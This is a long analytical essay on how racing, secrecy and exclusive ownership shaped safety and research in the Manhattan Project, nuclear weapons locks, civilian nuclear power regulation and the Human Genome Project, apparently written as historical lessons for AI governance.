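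According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet the laboratory was still working against the clock. By then the deadline was the end of the war. The belief that Germany was a rival had secured the money and the factories, and once these existed the project could continue without a rival. People who propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI usually admire the original's speed, much of which came from that belief about Germany, though it was out of date almost as soon as the spending began.

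### Which dangers the scientists took seriously

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in Robert Oppenheimer's group, noticed that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

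Fusion in the air would die out if, at every temperature, radiation carried away more energy than the fusion added. The physicists calculated that it would, even with deliberately pessimistic guesses about how readily nitrogen reacts. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the 1946 paper in which Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument. They found one "disquieting feature": the ratio of losses to gains shrinks as the temperature rises, to only about 1.6. However, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in either the atmosphere or the oceans.

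Ord gives the scientists credit for checking but criticises the conditions in which they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were judging whether it was safe to test. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, or that a few scientists could have been assigned to argue against the test. His best evidence is the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which Los Alamos predicted would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because one form of lithium that the scientists had treated as inert contributed to the explosion. They had spent much longer on the yield calculation than on the one about the atmosphere.

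The same laboratory was careless about smaller dangers. A lump of plutonium larger than the critical mass starts a chain reaction by itself, and a smaller lump will do so if the material around it reflects enough neutrons back. Los Alamos scientists measured how close a bomb core was to this point by moving reflecting material around it by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a brick of this material onto a core, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory switched these experiments from hand to remote control only after this second accident.

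Wartime haste doesn't explain either death well, since Japan had announced its surrender six days before the first accident. The habits probably began during the race, but nobody had to keep them afterwards. Externalities don't explain Slotin's accident either, because he was risking his own life and knew the danger better than almost anyone. Familiarity with the work may have mattered more.

Haste explains more at Hanford, the plant in Washington state that made the plutonium. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which let radioactive iodine escape through the chimneys. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 3% is left after the fuel has cooled for 40 days and about 0.1% after 80 days. In 1945 the operators let the fuel cool only briefly to get plutonium sooner, and most of the iodine the plant ever released escaped that year. After the war they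 waited longer, and the releases fell steeply.

Engineers put the liquid waste in single-walled steel tanks as a temporary measure during the war and went on building tanks of this type until 1964. Officials have since listed 67 of the 149 tanks as known or suspected leakers. The arms race with the Soviet Union kept up the demand for plutonium, but two decades was enough time to design a better tank. The government owned the plant, kept its records secret and answered to no outside regulator. People living nearby did not learn the scale of the iodine releases until 1986.

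The contrast between Hanford and the atmosphere calculation fits the economics of externalities. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed the scientists along with everyone else, and checking whether it could happen took a few physicists and very little of the budget. Hanford's waste mainly threatened its workers, its neighbours and later generations, and dealing with it properly would have required more money and reduced plutonium output.

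### Four years alone

The only two nuclear attacks in history took place in the first month of the American monopoly, when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount that the military planned to have a third bomb ready for 19 August 1945, and that President Truman then ordered that nobody use another without his explicit approval. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed nuclear material and weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and allowed the president to transfer them to the military. In the early years the commission kept the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the bombs. This was an effective safety measure, and it was easier to maintain while no enemy could destroy the weapons in a surprise nuclear attack.

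The act also made it illegal to pass atomic secrets to any foreign country, including allies such as Britain. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill in a private memorandum that full cooperation would continue after the war. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained broad access to American designs only in 1958. It might have wanted its own bomb in any case, but because of the act it spent years and scarce money solving problems that its scientists had already helped to solve.

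American officials also considered handing their nuclear monopoly to an international authority. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, reported in March 1946 that inspection alone could not stop countries from building bombs. Uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors serve both peaceful and military purposes, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. The group proposed that the authority own and run all dangerous facilities, leaving only harmless activities to individual countries. If a government seized a plant on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and perhaps a year to respond before it had bombs.

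Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations that the world had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first, then negotiating controls. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

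Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs, in exchange for what *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls a "pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later. If the Americans had disarmed first, they could not have checked for a hidden Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb whatever Baruch offered. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on a much weaker form of control, although Los Alamos National Laboratory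 still counts the Baruch Plan among the origins of modern nuclear safeguards.

Secrecy hindered Germany's nuclear program much more than the Soviet Union's, because the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project. German physicists mismeasured graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and rejected it. American scientists had kept their own graphite results secret, so the Germans never discovered the mistake and relied instead on heavy water, whose only source the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Soviets, Ord notes, learned from espionage in 1943 that their basic reactor design was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, also gave them the details of the plutonium bomb, which their first bomb closely copied.

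The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly only to 1950 or 1951. The most valuable information, that a bomb was possible, became public when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Soviets' main shortage was uranium. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and the head of the Soviet programme thought that captured German uranium had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for ever.

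Secrecy on the Soviet side also misled the Americans. Groves had thought the Soviets might need twenty years, and in July 1949, weeks before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to bargain it away. The physicist Niels Bohr had proposed in 1944 that the Allies tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had little downside because the Soviets already had the secrets. It is much less clear whether the plan would have prevented an arms race.

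The American monopoly only weakly supports the argument that a secure lead gives a careful leader time. The United States used part of that time to set up civilian control, but the monopoly lasted only about a fifth as long as Groves had thought it might, and it ended without an agreement. A longer monopoly might have allowed one, or might have made the Americans even less willing to compromise. The case is stronger evidence that secrecy cannot preserve a monopoly for long when a determined rival has good scientists and enough raw material, and knows the technology is possible.

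### A lock on a warhead

Once the Soviets had the bomb, the United States wanted its own weapons ready at short notice, so it stopped keeping the cores separate from the bombs and gave the military complete weapons, thousands of which went to Europe. Around 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew visited bases there with a group of inspectors. They found fully armed aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpits, and at one German airfield the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. Agnew asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without orders. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

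A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that interrupts the steps between arming a weapon and detonating it, so that someone who has the weapon but not the code cannot set it off. A higher authority holds the code and sends it with the order to fire. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks, and later models take codes of six or twelve digits. A six-digit code has a million possible values. Anyone who could try one every second would find it within twelve days, but if the lock shuts down after ten wrong guesses, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 100,000.

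The main worry is that a thief may try to bypass the lock rather than guess the code, as a car thief bypasses an ignition switch. Designers therefore put later PALs deep inside the warhead and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tampers with it. The details are secret. Other devices, rather than the PAL, guard against detonation in accidents such as fires and plane crashes. One isolates the firing circuit from stray electricity, and another is a part designed to fail in a fire so that the weapon cannot go off.

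In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the crash programme that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up. The armed forces had resisted the locks because a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They later accepted them, partly because locked weapons could be dispersed more safely, and dispersed weapons were harder for an enemy to destroy. Even with the technology available, many American weapons in Europe still had no PAL in 1974. A former launch officer later said that for years the code at missile silos in the United States had been eight zeros, though the Air Force disputed this.

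### Telling the enemy about it

Locks on American weapons could not protect Americans from an unauthorised Soviet launch. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks, known as PALs, in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The administration wanted to assure the Soviets that American weapons were under firm control and to encourage them to consider locks of their own. McNaughton explained the idea but did not share a design. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement to keep improving their own precautions against accidental and unauthorised use, again without exchanging devices. The Soviet Union did fit locks to its weapons, but outsiders cannot tell how much the speech influenced that decision.

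The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), asks why help of this kind sometimes goes through and sometimes stalls, even when both sides would benefit. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and attributes much of the difference to the technology itself. A general description may be enough for a simple device, because the other side's engineers can work out the rest. Sharing a complex device requires know-how that people pass on by working together, so it depends on scientists who know and trust each other. It also exposes more of what each side wants to hide.

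The most successful example of close cooperation was between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories, and the United States paid for secure railway wagons and protective containers for Russian warheads. The two governments were on unusually good terms, and Russia already had thousands of advanced weapons, so the Americans had less to give away.

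The same approach stalled with China. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997 and took part in the exchanges, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that in nuclear science, power, safety and security, China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". But the Clinton administration did not share PALs because it feared revealing too much about American warheads, and contacts between the laboratories broke off after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing weapon designs. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July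 2026.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, but not PALs. American officials had the same worry about warhead design, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make or control nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. They say they developed their own locks.

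The fear of revealing a design is strongest for the best locks, because a lock that nobody can bypass has to be part of the warhead, and explaining it in detail reveals something about the warhead too. Drawing on the history of PALs, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting. That advice suits complex devices better than simple ideas. McNaughton's speech was about a technical matter, and there is no sign that it helped the Soviets build better bombs.

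A second objection is that safer weapons may make a rival bolder. The American experience partly supports this, since locks helped persuade the armed forces to accept weapons that they had to disperse more widely. A rival with locks might move its weapons closer to the front or keep more of them on alert, and a country without nuclear weapons might expect help as a reward for building them. But Agnew saw fully armed aircraft on the runway before there were any locks. If a country will deploy its weapons anyway, withholding locks just leaves those weapons without a safeguard.

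The United States could therefore have good reasons to guard its bomb designs, since a rival that copied them would reduce American power. It could still gain by sharing the idea of the lock, because locks on a rival's weapons made Americans safer. The two interests conflict only when explaining the lock requires explaining the bomb, which was a serious problem with China and Pakistan but not with the general principle McNaughton described. The benefit is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many unauthorised launches the locks have prevented, if any.

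## Nuclear power: rival reactor builders and plant safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept bomb secrets in government hands, also kept private companies out of nuclear power. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of American nuclear regulation, this government monopoly unintentionally held back civilian reactors. Congress ended it in 1954, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would get ahead. The new law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote private nuclear power and to make sure it was safe.

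### Selling power stations at a loss

Electricity companies were slow to buy reactors, which cost more than coal plants and carried unfamiliar risks. By 1963 General Electric had not sold one for two years. It then offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt power station, Oyster Creek, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could beat coal. Its main rival, Westinghouse, copied the offer. Over the next three years the two firms sold twelve such "turnkey" plants, which were meant to be handed over ready to run, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

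The strategy succeeded in creating a market. American utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. The reactors also grew, because a large plant costs less per unit of electricity than a small one. Manufacturers had operating experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less, but they were soon selling reactors of 800 and 1,000 megawatts. The AEC had approved construction of 38 larger plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969. If the industry had built a few large plants first, it would have found their faults before repeating them in dozens of others.

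Rivalry was only one reason for this. Since the early 1950s, the same manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants faster than they gained experience with them, apparently with success, and they allowed large margins of error. By the late 1960s, though, the biggest coal plants were disappointing their owners too.

Size mattered more for safety in a reactor than in a coal plant. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7% of the reactor's full heat output. That is roughly 40 megawatts of heat in a plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity, and 200 megawatts in one that generates 1,000. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In the mid-1960s the AEC's experts realised that the molten fuel of a large reactor might break through, which made the emergency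 cooling system vital. In tests of such a system on a small model in 1970 and 1971, most of the water escaped before it reached the core. By then dozens of large plants were under construction, and the AEC tightened its rules but did not halt the work.

The AEC's safety reviewers could not keep up with reactor orders. Yearly orders more than quadrupled between 1965 and 1967, while the regulatory staff grew only from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971. In November 1966 the head of reactor licensing complained that his staff was already "swamped". According to Walker, other AEC offices worried that eager regulators might interfere with their programmes, and found it convenient to keep the regulatory staff small and overworked.

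The low prices did not last either. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost on average about twice their estimates, and those begun in the next two years cost about three times theirs. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (1992) links much of the increase to changes in safety rules. It adds that buyers and builders turned to cost-plus contracts, which pay builders their costs plus a fee, because they knew too little about reactors that kept getting larger and had no standard design. The two causes overlap, since regulators changed the rules partly because there was too little experience with these designs.

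Some free-market writers blame the government more than the manufacturers. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American think tank AIER, proposes removing all subsidies and leaving insurance and safety to the market. The government did lower the financial risk of building reactors quickly. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided $560 million of cover for a nuclear accident, mostly from public funds, and capped victims' claims at that amount. But even without the cap, no company could have paid in full for a major disaster.

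### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The industry had no reliable system for passing on such lessons, even though no patent prevented it and a warning would have cost almost nothing.

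The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat it as a natural experiment because it brought a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation for the whole American nuclear industry. Each company had learned that another's carelessness could damage its own business, which Askell and colleagues call a "shared downside". Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

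About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants. They spend around two weeks watching the work and interviewing staff, and they test control-room crews on a simulator. The team meets with the plant's managers to discuss the problems it has found, and the managers have to say how they will fix them. INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year it gathers the heads of all the companies and shows them how their plants compare.

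INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes. Its analysts pick out the ones that could lead to more serious events and send them to every operator with recommendations. At the next inspection, the team checks whether the plant has acted on the recommendations. A system like this would have given the operators at Three Mile Island a good chance of hearing about Davis-Besse.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. But the utilities that oversee it have also given it the authority to put pressure on them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Executives dislike getting a bad grade in front of their peers, and the plants' mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The engineer and blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

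Devanney traces INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at another plant exhausts that plant's insurance. In 1979, however, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of new rules and forced closures was probably more important. The maximum is now about $160 million. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell criticise the equal payments and conclude that charging riskier reactors more would make the industry safer.

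*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known study of INPO and presents the organization as a surprising success for self-regulation. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. Emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the government tightened its own regulation over the same period, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

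The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the government's backing. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the management had not changed enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning report, and its two top executives left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

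INPO's other weakness is secrecy. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. Defenders plausibly argue that managers admit mistakes more freely when the public will not read about them, but people who live near a plant then have to trust a body that the plant owners run. The NRC also works closely with INPO, and the two jointly wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

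Other industries have found the model hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, INPO's leaders explained their methods to the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission titled one chapter of its report "Safety is not proprietary". But oil companies compete for drilling sites and guard their methods. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping another.

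### When nuclear plants began to compete

Until the late 1990s, American regulators set electricity prices that covered a utility's costs plus a return on its investment. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and almost half of the country's 103 reactors went to independent companies that sold power at market prices. The rest stayed under the old system. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

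Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at plants that were sold with changes at plants that were not. Suppose that yearly incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others. The fall of 2 at the others reflects nationwide trends, so the estimated effect of the sale is the additional fall of 2 at the sold plants. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman also accounted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

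Fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction became less common at the plants that changed hands, relative to the others. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire at the Nuclear Plant*, for instance, reports only 3 to 14 fires a year across all American plants between 1987 and 2011.

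Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods for one of these measures, emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition had made it worse.

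The evidence on output is firmer. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by about 10%, mainly because plants spent less time shut down. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found the same effect with more years of data. The sales also gave large, experienced companies more reactors, so competition may not explain the whole increase, though company size seems to explain little of it.

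Plants could become more productive without becoming less safe because an unsafe plant may have to shut down, and it earns nothing while shut. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour brings in $1.44 million a day. Its fuel costs little, so a 30-day shutdown loses the owner about $43 million. If $1 million of maintenance cuts the chance of such a shutdown by 5 percentage points, it saves over $2 million on average, so the owner has good reason to pay for it. A regulated utility had less reason, because it could usually charge its customers for replacement power.

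The argument works only for faults that are likely to cost the owner money. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would cut the chance of a disaster by 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would do $300 billion of damage, the measure is worth $3 million to society. But if the owner could lose at most $15 billion, it is worth only $150,000 to the owner, who will not pay for it unless a regulator requires it. Hausman concedes that the risk of catastrophe, which matters most, cannot be measured directly. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant for good has less reason to repair it.

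Owners who earn money only while a plant is running may also put off inspections. In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse, the plant that had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, to check its reactor lid for cracks by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances was a large part of the reason for the delay. The plant stayed shut for two years, so even the company would have done better to inspect earlier. A utility still owned Davis-Besse, so the case does not contradict Hausman's results, but it shows how the incentive she describes can fail when a fault is hidden.

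Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a strong regulator. Under the NRC's rating system, a reactor in the lowest of five performance categories must shut down. All American reactors were in the top two categories in 2025. In 2026 NRC staff proposed changes to the inspection programme, partly in response to a presidential order that the agency "reduce unnecessary burdens". If the changes make an unsafe plant less likely to have to close, they also weaken the financial reason to keep it safe.

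These plants are not in a race, because a plant gains nothing by reaching the market before its neighbour. Hausman's results are good evidence about companies running established technology under strict supervision, but much weaker evidence about companies hurrying to build a new kind of reactor.

### A deadline of 4 July

President Trump started a contest among reactor builders in May 2025, when he ordered the Energy Secretary to have three advanced small reactors reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*). Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The Department of Energy first chose eleven projects from ten companies, including Aalo Atomics, Antares, Last Energy, Oklo, Radiant and Valar Atomics.

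Antares was the first to achieve criticality, in a test of its Mark-0 reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy. Valar was second, in June, with the Ward 250, which the US Air Force had flown to Utah (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). Deployable Energy, which was not among the original ten companies, was third with its Unity reactor around the end of June. The Department of Energy (2026) announced a fourth success, Aalo's, early on the Saturday of the deadline.

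At least three of the four were "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction is kept so weak that the reactor produces almost no heat. Such a test confirms the calculations about the fuel but provides little evidence that the cooling will work at full power or that the plant will run reliably for years, let alone sell electricity at a profit. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) points out that the administration had set the target itself and that the hard part comes next.

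The reactors needed approval from the Department of Energy instead of an NRC licence. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety orders and shown them to the companies but not to the public. The new orders dropped hundreds of pages of security requirements and loosened rules on groundwater and record-keeping. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the changes were wrecking the oversight that had prevented another Three Mile Island. The department answered that cutting unnecessary rules would encourage innovation without endangering safety. Two developers, Valar and Last Energy, had already joined several states in suing the NRC, arguing that very small reactors are too harmless to need its licence.

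The developers are right that a tiny reactor at zero power can do far less damage than a large plant. But the programme makes one department responsible for both meeting a deadline and deciding whether the reactors are safe enough. Congress split up the AEC in the 1970s largely because the agency had to both promote and regulate reactors. The results show that companies can build test reactors quickly when the government wants them to, but nobody yet knows whether the looser rules are safe for reactors that run at full power for years.

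### Monopolies can be in a hurry too

France built its reactors without rival utilities. After the oil crisis of 1973, the state electricity company EDF ordered them in large batches from a single manufacturer, and more than fifty were running within about twenty years. The programme was at least as hurried as the American one, but EDF built many copies of a few designs, which made it easier to apply lessons from one plant to others. None of these reactors has had an accident like Three Mile Island.

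Using the same design everywhere also spreads its faults. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in safety-related pipes at one plant, and soon had to keep a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs. A single owner does not guarantee honest reporting either. In *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) studied more than 19,000 safety events that EDF reported between 1997 and 2015, but had to restrict their analysis to types of event that plant managers could not miss or leave out, because managers sometimes fail to detect or report the others.

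The Soviet state had no commercial rivals, but its production plans had deadlines. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, went into service in December 1983, in time to count towards that year's plan. Its operators had not yet shown that, during a power cut, the slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running until the emergency generators started. They were testing this again on 26 April 1986, with several safety systems switched off, when the reactor exploded.

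The reactor also had a dangerous flaw: in some conditions, the control rods meant to stop the chain reaction briefly sped it up as they entered the core. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had pointed to problems with this type of reactor, and engineers observed the rods' effect in tests in Lithuania in 1983. The authorities kept the details of the accident secret and did not correct the rods. The operators at Chernobyl did not know that pressing the emergency shutdown button could make things worse. American companies had also failed to pass on a warning before Three Mile Island, but journalists, courts and a public inquiry then made the failure hard to ignore, a kind of pressure the Soviet nuclear industry did not face after 1975.

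Chernobyl also persuaded operators in other countries that an accident at one plant could hurt them all. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how the accident led to an international counterpart of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the association in Moscow in 1989 and began to inspect each other's plants and exchange accident reports.

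## Genes and proteins: what racing and exclusive ownership did to research

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure precisely how competition affects them, but biology offers far more cases. Scientists have sequenced tens of thousands of human genes and worked out the shapes of more than a hundred thousand proteins, some in a race and some not. A company had exclusive control of some of the genes for a year or two. Economists have used these differences to estimate how racing and exclusive control affect research.

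### The race for the human genome

The human genome consists of about three billion chemical "letters" of DNA, and sequencing it means finding their order. The public Human Genome Project, an international consortium, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers formed a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years.

Machines could read only a few hundred letters of DNA at a time. Both teams therefore broke DNA into random fragments, read them, and had computers join them where they overlapped. The public project first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it had mapped, then broke up each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once. This avoided the slow mapping but made reassembly harder, because the genome is full of repeated passages that seem to fit in several places.

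After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft before the near-perfect sequence it had originally planned. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers credit Celera with the change in plans, though faster sequencing machines would probably have saved some time anyway. On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, a leader of the public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that both teams had a draft. They published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project kept filling the gaps until April 2003 and produced the more careful version.

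The two teams had opposite rules about sharing. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the heads of the largest public laboratories had agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. A laboratory that broke the new rule could expect it to count against its next grant application.

Celera let anyone view its data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them. Firms that wanted to develop products from the data had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. The customers knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said, "They didn't want to wait for it." The arrangement also helped Celera in the race, because it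 could use the public project's data to assemble its own draft, while the public project could not republish Celera's.

### What happened to Celera's genes

Celera had exclusive control of 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, until the public project also sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. Williams compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. She looked at how much scientists later published about each gene, whether they linked it to a disease or other trait, and whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it.

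| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Ownership does not explain all of this difference, because Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. The public project had deliberately targeted some genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 publications per gene.

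Two further tests deal with this problem better. One follows the same genes over time. When a gene passed from Celera's control into the public domain, the number of publications about it each year rose by about 0.11 relative to other genes, compared with an average of 0.24. The number stayed at the higher level, so scientists had not just been saving up finished papers until the restrictions ended.

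The other test compares the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene do not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of exclusive control was close to random. Scientists later published about both groups at similar rates, but knowledge about the second group remained roughly a year behind. Across her tests, Williams estimates that exclusive control reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%.

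In theory, Celera's control should have done very little harm, because Celera and a firm with a profitable idea for using its data would both gain from a deal. Williams suggests several reasons why deals may have failed. Celera could not know what a genetic test would cost to develop, so the two sides might disagree about a fair price. A firm that explained its idea also risked giving it to a competitor, since Celera developed tests itself. Even academics, who could use the data free of charge, were unsure of the terms. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

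Some researchers may have switched to other genes, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller. Williams also does not estimate the benefit of Celera's entry. A rough calculation suggests that it could have exceeded the loss from exclusivity. If Celera controlled 1,047 genes for one year and 635 for two, the total is 2,317 gene-years, or about one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. Even if every year of control meant a full year of lost research on that gene, a race that made the average gene available more than a month sooner would have made up for it, assuming the genes were equally valuable.

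But this does not show that the exclusivity was necessary once Celera had the data. Williams points out that a government could have paid the company a lump sum to release the data. The prospect of such a payment might also have drawn Celera into the race.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Celera relied on contracts to protect these genes, and most of its patent applications failed. Sampat and Williams (2019) studied patents instead in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matching the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable than other genes before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading.

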